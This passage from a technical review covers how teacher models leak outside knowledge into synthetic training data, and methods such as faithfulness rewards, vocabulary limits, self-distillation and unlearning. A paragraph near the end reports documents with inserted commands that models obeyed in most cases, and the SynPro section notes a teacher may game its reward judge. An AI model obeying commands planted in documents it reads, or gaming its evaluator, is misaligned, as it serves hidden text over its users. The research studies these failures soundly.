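
A developer can also check the answers after the teacher has written them. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this at IBM. The researchers wanted to train chatbots without relying on GPT-4, so they used Mixtral, an openly available model, as the teacher. For each subject, they gave Mixtral documents such as manuals and textbooks, along with a few questions and answers written by people, and had it write new ones from the documents. They then used a different prompt to have Mixtral judge whether each answer was faithful to the source.

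The method produced 617,000 examples about documents, plus almost as many that taught skills such as writing. It was meant to cover subjects the teacher had never studied, so the check was mainly there to catch made-up answers. Sudalairaj and colleagues don't report how many answers failed the check or how accurate it was. Their student models did well on general benchmarks, but these models trained on both kinds of data, so the scores don't show whether the check helped.

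A teacher model is poor at detecting facts it has added from outside the source document, because it is likely to accept as correct what it learned in training. A checker model from another company would have much the same problem, since widely known facts, such as the sinking of the *Titanic*, are in every modern model's training data. Filtering with a checker also discards useful data, because even good checkers wrongly flag some claims that the document supports.

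The scoring instructions can make leakage worse. For the skills examples, LAB's judge gave its top score to detailed answers that demonstrated expert knowledge, and a lower score to answers that were correct but brief. This is reasonable when the task is to write an email. For answers about a document, the same scale would favour those in which the teacher had added the most outside knowledge.

### Filtering existing answers by date

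Sometimes a developer only needs to keep out knowledge from after a certain date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a series of models trained for financial research, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. A model can't be used to fairly test whether news predicted a company's share performance if its training data included that performance.

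The researchers filtered three public instruction collections, one of which GPT-3 had written, rather than having a teacher write new data. They kept about 425,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4.1 checked each conversation for anything that appeared after 1999, or anything older that became important only later. They prompted it to reject doubtful cases. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and they kept only pairs it accepted with a confidence of 10. They used the same pre-2000 set for every model, including the one with a 2024 cutoff.

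The checker's prior knowledge hindered checking in LAB, but it is useful here because GPT-4.1 can recognise an anachronism only if its training covered when the item first appeared.

The finished models did not correctly name any president or major event from after their cutoffs. But this test covered only six elections and six famous events, so it could easily miss leaks of less prominent facts.

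The filter's main weakness is that it checks what a conversation mentions rather than when it was written. Suppose an answer says that internet shares were dangerously overpriced in 1999. The filter could reasonably accept it, because some people said so at the time. But if nearly every answer on the subject said the same, the student would learn a view shaped by the crash that followed. The formal argument by He and colleagues that their training data contains no leakage assumes that every accepted pair dates from before the cutoff, though they acknowledge that the filter is imperfect.

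The filter also does not remove modern style, which is one reason Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data for talkie. Style matters less in a test of stock forecasts, where the main danger is knowledge of later events.

In a trading test by He et al., models with up-to-date training had a smaller advantage over the others than in the team's earlier work without instruction tuning. The team suspects that training every model on the same filtered, pre-2000 material may have made models from different periods more alike.

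The 1999 model won only 12.6% of comparisons with a Qwen chat model of similar size. This result is weak evidence of how much filtering lowers performance, because the Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as much text before instruction tuning.

### Rewarding faithfulness during training

Prompts and filters leave the teacher itself unchanged. In a method called SynPro, Yu and Xiong trained the teacher to stay close to its source. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their teacher, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, learned to rephrase web pages and to reformat them, for example as questions and answers. The total reward for each output was

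r = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence.

Quality is a grade for the writing, and influence estimates how much the text would help the student at its current stage of training. Faithfulness is either 1 or 0. A rephrased page scores 1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Its BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, is at least 0.65.
- Another model judges that it keeps the original's structure, such as paragraphs or lists.
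- It is at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

The length limit leaves the teacher little room to add outside facts as background, since a 60-word newspaper paragraph can grow to only 75 words. But a leak as short as "She later sank" could still get through, because it adds only three words and would barely change the similarity score.

These tests don't work on reformatted text because it looks too different from its source, so Yu and Xiong trained a small Qwen model to decide whether the output was correct and supported by the page. It learned from 10,000 judgements by a Gemini model and was 95% accurate on a validation set.

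They then tested three versions of the teacher on 1,000 pages that it had not seen during training.

| Version of the teacher | Reformatted text judged faithful | Average BERTScore of rephrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34.8% | 0.68 |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 0.52 |
| Trained with the faithfulness reward | 96.1% | 0.75 |

The 96.1% figure probably overstates the improvement, because the judge that produced it also supplied the reward during training, and the teacher may have learned to score well with that particular judge. Yu and Xiong also compared the names in each reformatted text with those in the original. Agreement exceeded 80% in 76% of texts from the fully trained teacher and 62% of texts from the teacher that had only the prompt, a much smaller gap.

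The 34.8% figure is not a fair measure of source-only prompting either, because the reformatting prompt had an instruction to give correct answers but none against using outside information. Many of the failures were probably just mistakes, which are common for a model of this size. The experiment therefore does not show how well the reward would keep a knowledgeable teacher to the source.

Adding the three rewards together also means that an unfaithful output can earn a high total if it is well written and useful to the student, and a leaked fact may be useful. To set a firmer limit, a developer could multiply the other rewards by the faithfulness score, so that an unfaithful output earns nothing.

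This approach requires access to the teacher's weights, which rules out most commercial models. It also takes more computing power. Yu and Xiong report that SynPro used about five times as much GPU time as repeating the original text for a student with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion.

### Limiting the teacher's vocabulary

Luo and colleagues used the strictest limit for TypewriterLM. To keep out modern language as well as modern facts, they restricted the words themselves.

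Let p be a passage from an old text, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou", along with pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. An answer y is acceptable only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A,

and every number in y also appears in p. A program compares the words and discards the whole answer if even one fails. The program has no knowledge of history, so it can't excuse a modern fact because the fact is true.

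To allow for scanning errors and grammar, the program can rejoin a word split by a hyphen or page break, separate two words that the scanner ran together, and accept limited changes to word endings. The corrected form must still be traceable to the passage.

Suppose the passage reads, "The White Star liner *Titanic* leaves Southampton for New York on Wednesday, 10 April. She will call at Cherbourg and Queenstown, and is due to arrive a week after sailing." The table shows how the rule would treat four invented answers, assuming "not" is on the list of function words.

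| Answer | Relation to the passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* struck an iceberg and sank. | Leaked | Rejected: "struck", "iceberg" and "sank" are missing |
| The *Titanic* will not arrive in New York. | Leaked | Accepted |
| The ship stops at Cherbourg and Queenstown. | Grounded | Rejected: "ship" and "stops" are missing |
| She is due in New York on 17 April. | Grounded | Rejected: "17" is missing |

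The rule accepts the second answer, which reveals the disaster using only permitted words. It rejects the third, a faithful paraphrase, and the fourth, which follows from the passage by simple arithmetic. These errors occur because the rule checks vocabulary, which is an imperfect proxy for grounding.

A rough calculation shows that the rule still leaves room for leakage. If the passage and the function words provide 300 different words, each word in an answer can carry at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, compared with about 14.9 bits for a vocabulary of 30,000 words. A ten-word answer under the rule could therefore carry up to about 82 bits, and revealing whether the ship arrived takes only one bit.

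In practice, the rule should work much better than this suggests, because most later events are hard to describe without later names and terms. A passage from 1912 is unlikely to contain "television" or "Roosevelt's New Deal". The protection is weaker for longer passages, since a book contains far more words to choose from than a paragraph.

The rule also depends on the passage being as old as its record says. The volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that mentions Czechoslovakia had entered TypewriterLM's collection under the wrong date. If Luo and colleagues had drawn an answer from that passage, the program would have accepted "Czechoslovakia" as the passage spelled it. It would also accept wording taken from a modern footnote in an old book.

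### Building TypewriterLM's instruction sets

Luo and colleagues used the vocabulary rule to build a small instruction set and a large one. For the small set, they generated candidate answers from old passages and had a language model rank them by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. They kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus wrote questions for these answers, and people reviewed the questions.

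They kept the set small partly so that training would not change the model's historical language much. The approach follows earlier work suggesting that a few well-chosen examples can teach a model to follow instructions.

The dataset also includes 30 longer conversations, bringing the total to 1,030 examples. Half of these conversations came from old texts written as dialogue, including catechisms and exchanges by Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the assistant's replies copied word for word from the speeches.

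For the large set of 287,860 question-answer pairs, Luo and colleagues supplied answers that had passed the vocabulary rule and had their own historical model, trained on the first 1,000 examples, write the questions. A language model then judged whether each question matched its answer. Developers normally supply the questions and have a model write the answers.

The vocabulary rule covers only the answers. A question such as "Why did the *Titanic* never arrive?" would reveal the outcome even if the answer contained only words from the passage. People could catch such questions in the small set, but the large set relied on the historical model's lack of such knowledge and on a judge that mainly assessed coherence.

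The researchers used LoRA to train one version of TypewriterLM on each set, for 15 epochs on the small set and one on the large set. Both versions recalled almost nothing from after 1913, though the base model had recalled almost nothing either.

### What the vocabulary limit costs

Luo and colleagues tested whether the restricted answers had made TypewriterLM a less useful assistant by comparing it with GPT-1900, which was trained on unrestricted answers from modern models. They started with a standard set of 805 requests and removed those that needed modern knowledge, leaving 388. They used GPT-4o mini to pick the better of the two models' answers to each request, showing it the answers in both orders so that position would not affect the result.

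The two versions of TypewriterLM won 46.5% and 42.0% of these comparisons. In an earlier version of the paper, the figures were 43.4% and 45.1%, so the difference between the two models probably means little. With 388 requests, chance alone could move a win rate by about five percentage points in either direction, so 46.5% is compatible with a tie, while 42.0% suggests a real disadvantage.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary rule. TypewriterLM usually lost even though it has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the restriction may have hurt its answers more than the win rates suggest. But the judge, GPT-4o mini, was also a modern model. It may have preferred GPT-1900's answers because they resembled its own style, and a historian might prefer the ones it marked down.

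Luo and colleagues also used IFEval, which contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. They describe TypewriterLM's results as competitive with those of GPT-1900 and talkie, but under strict marking those two models followed only 19.3% and 19.5% of the individual instructions. Because all three models failed most of the test, their similar scores are weak evidence that the restriction did no harm.

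### Losing the teacher's useful additions

Developers often choose a strong teacher because it can explain things that a document leaves out. For example, if a repair manual only lists a bolt's tightening torque as 25 newton metres, a good teacher might add what a newton metre is and what happens if the bolt is too tight. Restricting the teacher to the manual removes that explanation, and a student trained on the restricted text may be able to repeat the number but not help someone who doesn't understand it. Gan and Liu's theory supports this concern, since in it the information the teacher adds is a main reason synthetic data works.

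A teacher that adds no outside facts can still rephrase a passage, connect statements from different pages and work out what they imply. The experiments with EntiGraph and rewritten web pages suggest that most of the benefit comes from this kind of work.

Yu and Xiong provide more direct evidence that faithfulness and usefulness can go together. They trained 400-million-parameter students on a fixed collection of web text plus different kinds of rewritten text. They estimated how much fresh web text would have produced the same benchmark score, and compared that amount with the estimate for a student that repeated the collection instead.

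| Training text | Average benchmark accuracy | Equivalent fresh text, relative to repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Original text repeated | 46.8% | 1.0 times |
| With rewrites, no faithfulness reward | 48.5% | 2.1 times |
| With rewrites, all rewards | 50.3% | 5.2 times |

The faithfulness reward made the rewritten text more useful. The largest gain was on a common-sense test, where accuracy was 38.8% with the reward and 32.0% without it. The reward made almost no difference on two of the three science tests.

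These results don't fully address the concern about strong teachers, because the teacher in this experiment had only about a billion parameters. Much of what it added was probably wrong or irrelevant, so removing it would help. A frontier model's additions would more often be true and well chosen. To measure what a student loses when such a teacher is restricted, a developer could have the teacher write two sets of text about the same documents, one with background and one without, and train a student on each.

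The amount of useful text lost also depends on the kind of restriction. In principle, a grounding check or a faithfulness reward can accept paraphrases and deductions. The vocabulary rule rejects many of them, so it discards useful text that poses no risk of leakage. This may be worthwhile for a historical model, where modern wording is itself a problem, but it would make little sense for a company that wants clear answers about its manuals.

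The developer can recover useful background by adding sources instead of relaxing the limit. If the teacher gets an engineering textbook along with the repair manual, it can base its explanation of newton metres on a source the developer knows. This works less well with the vocabulary rule, because adding a 1910 dictionary to the *Titanic* passage would allow not only "ship" and "stops" but also "iceberg" and "sank".

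### What a restricted teacher takes from the document

A teacher that adds no outside knowledge still determines which parts of the document the student sees. Alimaskina and colleagues traced the generated questions and tasks back to the text that supported them. Even after about 65,000 items, between 14% and 25% of the text in the clinical records had not been used to support any item, depending on the model, while other passages had been used repeatedly. Varying the type of prompt helped only partly, because different types often led the models to use the same passages.

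A passage's appearance affected how many questions were about it. When the researchers put a banner above an unremarkable paragraph, calling it the most important in the excerpt, the share of questions about that paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. Headings, tables and leftover web code also attracted questions.

A badly cleaned document can spoil the training data even if every answer is faithful to it. Alimaskina and colleagues scattered copies of a meaningless block of web code through their documents and had six models write questions. They then tried two remedies. In one, they asked for four questions at a time, each about a different aspect of the excerpt. In the other, they assigned each question to a particular sentence. The table shows the average share of questions about the inserted code.

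| Method | Research paper | Clinical records | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four different questions at a time | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| One assigned sentence per question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Old books contain similar clutter, such as library stamps and notices added during scanning. Luo and colleagues removed many of these from their collection before training. Any left in a source passage would pass the vocabulary rule, because their words would be in the passage.

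A document can also contain text that looks like a command. When Alimaskina and colleagues inserted instructions into documents, such as an order to refuse the request, the models followed them instead of doing the assigned task in 87.7% of cases on average. Stronger models were sometimes more vulnerable. When the inserted text forbade a summary the prompt had requested, Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 32 billion parameters obeyed it 26%, 74% and 95% of the time, respectively. Removing sentences that matched a list of suspicious phrases cut the overall average to 12.6% and kept almost all the legitimate text. The list may work less well on commands with different wording.

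Assigning a sentence to each question could also reduce leakage through the choice of topic, which the other restrictions don't prevent. If each sentence receives the same number of questions, the share of questions about lifeboats will roughly match the share of the article about them. However, such questions may miss connections between sentences. In the *Titanic* passage, the sailing date is in the first sentence and the length of the voyage is in the second, so a teacher working on one sentence at a time might never generate a question about when the ship was due.

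## Replacing the stronger teacher

A developer can choose a teacher that knows no more than the student instead of restricting a stronger one. Yang came close to this by using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in place of GPT-4 Turbo for EntiGraph. Luo and colleagues also came close by having TypewriterLM write questions for its own training data. A more thorough approach uses the same model as teacher and student. Only the teacher is given the source document, so the document is the only intended difference between them.

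### One model in both roles

Training needs a document, a question about it and an answer. At each position in the answer, the same model gives two sets of probabilities for the next token k:

T(k) = P(k | document, question, answer so far)

S(k) = P(k | question, answer so far)

T comes from the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and S from the student. Training usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

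D(T‖S) = Σ T(k) log [T(k) / S(k)],

averaged over the answer. This is the logit distillation loss with the teacher's own entropy subtracted, which makes it zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the same modern model is both teacher and student, and the document is the April 1912 paragraph. When asked when the *Titanic* leaves Southampton, the teacher assigns 10 April a probability close to 1 and the student may assign it much less, so training raises the student's probability for that date. When asked what happened to the ship, both already assign a high probability to the answer that she sank, so the divergence is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing.

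Leakage is still possible in one sense. A model's weights may encode a fact that the model produces only when a document mentions a related name. Training can then enable the student to state that fact without the document, even though no better-informed model supplied it. Hidden traits also pass more easily between models that share weights, but an unmodified copy of the student has no traits that the student lacks.

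### From instructions to facts

Researchers first used this method, called context distillation, to build a style or a set of instructions into a model. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used it to update a model's knowledge. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025) used it, under the name prompt distillation, to teach models the contents of ordinary documents.

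Their student was the teacher plus a LoRA adapter, so switching the adapter off turned the student back into the teacher. They sampled varied answers, accepting that some would contain errors. Such errors do little harm because the answer is only an input, and the student learns the teacher's probabilities at each position, including the low probability of a wrong word.

Kujanpää and colleagues also relate the loss to information theory. Averaged over possible documents, the divergence equals the mutual information between the document and the next token. This is exact only if the student's prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions across those documents. The loss measures the effect of the document when the teacher's knowledge is fixed, whereas leakage, I(Y; K | D), measures how much the text depends on that knowledge when the document is fixed.

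The experiments tested Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models on Wikipedia passages, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with about 200 passages and 1,000 questions for each source. Each model wrote its own training questions from the passages, without access to the test questions. Models trained with prompt distillation did better than models given ordinary fine-tuning on answers, and they could answer without the passages as well as a system that looked them up. Looking up documents was harder to beat on HotpotQA, where a question may require facts from several passages, but combining it with prompt distillation improved the results.

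Kujanpää and colleagues also tried larger models as answer writers and teachers. Those versions reintroduce a better-informed model, so only the single-model version fully removes the stronger teacher.

### Learning what the student would never guess

Ichihara and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which the teacher guides the student's own answers. This method lets the student learn from its own mistakes, but Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) found in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that it teaches the contents of documents poorly, for two reasons.

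One is that on-policy methods usually minimise the reverse divergence, D(S‖T). To raise the probability of token k, training adjusts the student's raw score for it. The slopes of the two losses with respect to that score are

forward: S(k) − T(k)

reverse: S(k) × [log(S(k)/T(k)) − D(S‖T)].

The reverse slope includes the factor S(k), so it is tiny when the student gives the token a low probability. Suppose the teacher, with the document, gives a token a probability of 98% and the student gives it 1 in 1,000, and both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The forward loss then pushes the token up about 90 times as hard as the reverse loss. Facts found only in the document are the ones to which the student gives a low probability.

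The other problem is that the student's own answers go wrong early. If a document gives a code as ABCD and the student starts with X, the teacher can only give feedback on text that follows X. The student gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC until it has learned the first letter.

Cho and colleagues confirmed both problems with a document that listed 64 random codes, which no model could have learned beforehand. With the reverse loss, the students learned slowly regardless of where the answers came from. With the forward loss, students trained on the correct codes learned even long ones, while students trained on their own answers failed beyond a few dozen tokens.

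Their remedy, Adaptive-Policy Distillation, gives the teacher more influence where the document matters most. At each position it computes

g = 1 − exp(−D(T‖S)/τ),

where τ is a setting that controls how readily the teacher intervenes. It then draws the next token from the mixture (1 − g)S + gT and minimises

(1 − g) D(S‖T) + g D(T‖S).

When the two roles agree, g is near zero and the student trains on its own text. When they disagree strongly, g approaches one, so the teacher chooses the word and the forward loss trains the student to predict it.

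The researchers trained a separate student on each of 20 language-processing papers and 20 biomedical articles, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The students then answered questions without access to the documents. The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores are based on word overlap for the papers and on the rank of the first correct answer for the articles.

| Method | Llama, papers | Llama, articles | Qwen, papers | Qwen, articles |
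|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Student's own answers, reverse loss | 39.0 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 27.6 |
| Fixed teacher answers, forward loss | 44.2 | 39.9 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Fixed teacher answers, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.5 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| New teacher answers at each step, forward loss | 51.5 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
| Adaptive-Policy Distillation | 55.8 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
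| No training, document supplied | 76.4 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 71.3 |

Even the best method achieved only about half to two-thirds of the improvement from supplying the document. Ordinary fine-tuning beat distillation on fixed answers for Llama, though not for Qwen, so distillation does not always have the advantage that Kujanpää and colleagues reported.

The new method's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, which uses test questions that GPT-5.4 wrote. On 62 questions that people wrote about the papers, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than Adaptive-Policy Distillation (47.1 against 45.3 with Llama, and 38.2 against 37.8 with Qwen), but these differences are too small to establish a winner.

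Learning a document also damaged other abilities. Llama's average on six general tests fell from 51.7% to about 42% with the new method and to 44% with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen lost only one to three points with any method. To limit such damage, Kujanpää and colleagues penalize changes in the student's responses to unrelated instructions.

In these experiments, the student wrote the answers, but a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, still wrote the training questions and had to give a supporting quotation from the document with each one. This left it little chance to pass on facts, but its choice of questions determined which parts of the document the student practised.

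### Teaching talkie about the years after 1930

A historical language model suits this method because it should know almost nothing about the facts it will learn. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, talkie, in a benchmark that measures how well AI agents improve training data. In one task, an agent had to teach talkie about people and events after 1930, using Wikipedia summaries.

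The instruction-tuned version of talkie served as both teacher and student. The agent submitted examples that each contained a supporting text, a question and an answer. The teacher received all three, the student received only the question and answer, and training minimised the forward divergence over the answer. The agent could change the examples but not the training method. It had 24 hours and up to 20 rounds of training and testing, and each round started from the original talkie.

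The main test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. A separate test measured whether talkie retained its knowledge of earlier times. The researchers counted the option with the highest average log-probability per token as talkie's answer, to avoid penalising it for following instructions badly. The table shows averages over three runs for some of the seven agents.

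| Training data | New facts | Older knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.10% | 47.84% |
| Made with human-designed rules | 48.40% | 48.55% |
| Made by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.40% | 49.38% |
| Made by Claude-4.7 | 54.93% | 50.37% |
| Made by GLM-5.2 | 57.60% | 47.15% |
| Made by Kimi-3 | 60.60% | 48.71% |

The untrained score doesn't mean that talkie knew 39% of the facts, because a model can guess or reject implausible options. But the 21.5-point rise with Kimi-3's data is too large to be chance. Knowledge of earlier times barely changed on average, although it fell to 41.89% in one of GPT-5.6-Sol's runs.

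The 60.60% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents saw their scores on the new facts after each round, and Yuan and colleagues report the best round from each run. Kimi-3's first attempts averaged only 50.7%. Much of the later improvement may be real. In one run, Kimi-3 replaced up to ten question-answer pairs per source with five selected pairs and paraphrases of them, and accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. That fits the evidence that students learn facts better from varied repetition. But a test on facts not used in the feedback would give a fairer estimate.

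### Who writes the questions and answers

Although talkie supplied the probabilities, modern models helped write the text. The rules barred agents from processing examples one by one, so the agents wrote programs that used Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, to generate data in bulk. Qwen's training data covers the decades after 1930, so it could add facts that are missing from the Wikipedia summaries.

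The loss should block many of these additions. Suppose a summary mentions only that Japan signed a peace treaty in 1951, and Qwen's answer adds that this happened in San Francisco. The teacher, talkie, has no basis for predicting that city, so it gives the name a low probability. The student learns to match that low probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same answer would train it to produce the name.

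The supporting text is more vulnerable to leakage. If Qwen rewrote the summary and added the city, talkie would read the city as part of the source and pass it to the student. A question's premise can also contain leaked knowledge, but training does not teach the student to produce the questions.

Yuan and colleagues require the Wikipedia summary to support every test fact directly. They describe no similar check on the supporting texts and answers that agents submit for training. The test therefore can't show whether talkie learned a fact from the summaries or from Qwen, which may know the same facts.

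The data made with human-designed rules provides cleaner evidence because no language model helped construct it, and it still raised accuracy by 9.3 points. Most of the additional improvement from the agents' data probably also came from Wikipedia, because the summaries contained the tested facts and a model as small as Qwen3-4B has memorized relatively few of them.

A simple program could strengthen the benchmark by rejecting any supporting text that does not appear word for word in the Wikipedia collection. To measure leakage directly, the researchers could alter some dates in the collection before the agents see it and count how often talkie prefers the real dates to the altered ones.

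### Text that gives away the hidden document

A teacher that sees extra material may also write text that depends on it, which is a problem because the student will never have that material. Cho and colleagues told their question writer never to mention "the passage" or "the article", and removed questions that did. But one of the training answers they print includes "The text explicitly states", followed by a quotation. A student trained on such answers could learn to cite a text it cannot see.

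This kind of dependence can do serious damage in mathematics. Developers often train a model on its own correct solutions. When it can't solve a problem, some show it the answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on Qwen3-8B. The model solved the same 935 problems with and without the answer in view. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

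On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second scored 44.4%. Checking final answers can't prevent this drop, because every solution in both training sets was correct.

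The harm came mainly from the instruction to write towards the answer. When the researchers showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

A model told to reach a known answer often states it early and then argues for it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of solutions, compared with 26.6% when the model could not see the answer. A student trained on only the solutions that stated the answer early scored 64.2%. Deleting only the first line that gave the answer in each training solution raised the score to 88.8%. A student trained on ordinary solutions to the same problems scored 94.0%.

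Training on solutions to programming problems written this way also lowered the student's score by about nine points, but there was no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. This suggests that a student learning facts from a document is at less risk than one learning to reason about it, although Lee, Lee and colleagues did not test training on documents.

### Hiding the source without hiding its content

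Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAnchor*, measured how often a teacher openly refers to material hidden from the student. They wanted to train models to propose research ideas from a set of earlier papers. The student would see only those papers, while the teacher also saw notes extracted from a later paper that built on them, including the gap it addressed and criteria that a good proposal should meet.

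They used Qwen3-8B to generate 50 proposals with each of seven prompts, five for each of ten problems. They searched the proposals for phrases such as "the rubric says" and also read every one. The table covers four of the seven prompts.

| How the teacher received the notes | Proposals that revealed them | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no precautions | 50 of 50 | 83.6% |
| As observations it had already made | 0 of 50 | 100% |
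| As desired qualities of the proposal | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| As single keywords | 0 of 50 | 52.2% |

Zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and the proposals cover only ten problems. But the difference from the unprotected prompt is far too large to be chance.

The measure counts only references to the notes and direct quotations from them. When the teacher received the notes as its own observations, it stopped mentioning them but still met every criterion, so their content was still reaching the proposals. That is desirable if the student can infer the same ideas from the earlier papers, but otherwise the student learns to assert conclusions it has no basis for.

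The student met 10.9% of the criteria on new problems before training. After training on the proposals in which the teacher treated the notes as its own observations, it met 16.3%, which is some evidence that the training was useful. But the comparison of prompts covers only the generated text, so it does not show how much the unprotected proposals would have harmed a student.

### Removing knowledge from the teacher first

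A developer who uses the same model as teacher and student gives up the abilities of a stronger teacher. If the developer wants to exclude only one subject, they could instead remove knowledge of that subject from a strong teacher before using it to teach. This might suit instruction training for filtered models like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing certain knowledge or abilities. They usually hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and a little further training can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student of such a model would inherit the hidden knowledge.

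They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then used three existing methods to suppress its Korean. They then trained a randomly initialized student to match the suppressed model's probabilities. In a second experiment, they suppressed multiplication and division while trying to preserve addition and subtraction.

The researchers tried to restore the missing abilities with up to 500 steps of further training, to see how much of them remained. They tried several learning rates and judged each model by the rate that restored the most. The suppressed models recovered quickly, but their students recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the removed material.

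Another experiment shows why the fresh weights matter. The researchers trained two students to match a model that had never learned Korean. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like their teacher, but the first relearned Korean much faster because its weights still held some of the knowledge that its outputs no longer showed.

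The protection from distillation also depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the suppressed operations. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from that teacher gave weaker protection.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. The damaged weights are

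(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. Greater damage gave better protection but required more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the protection of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

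The method did less well on a more realistic problem, removing hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 2 2B. It made that knowledge harder to restore but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, using text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

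The main experiments are encouraging for preventing leakage because little of the hidden ability reached the students, even when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities. But Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, and a teacher might lose most of a subject while keeping a few well-known facts about it. Researchers could test this by teaching a model several hundred invented facts, making it unlearn half of them, training a new student on its outputs, and testing the student on both halves.

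The method also requires examples of what the teacher should forget. A developer can collect these for a defined subject such as biological weapons. For a historical model, the examples would have to cover nearly everything people have written about since the cutoff, so training a teacher only on older text would probably be easier.
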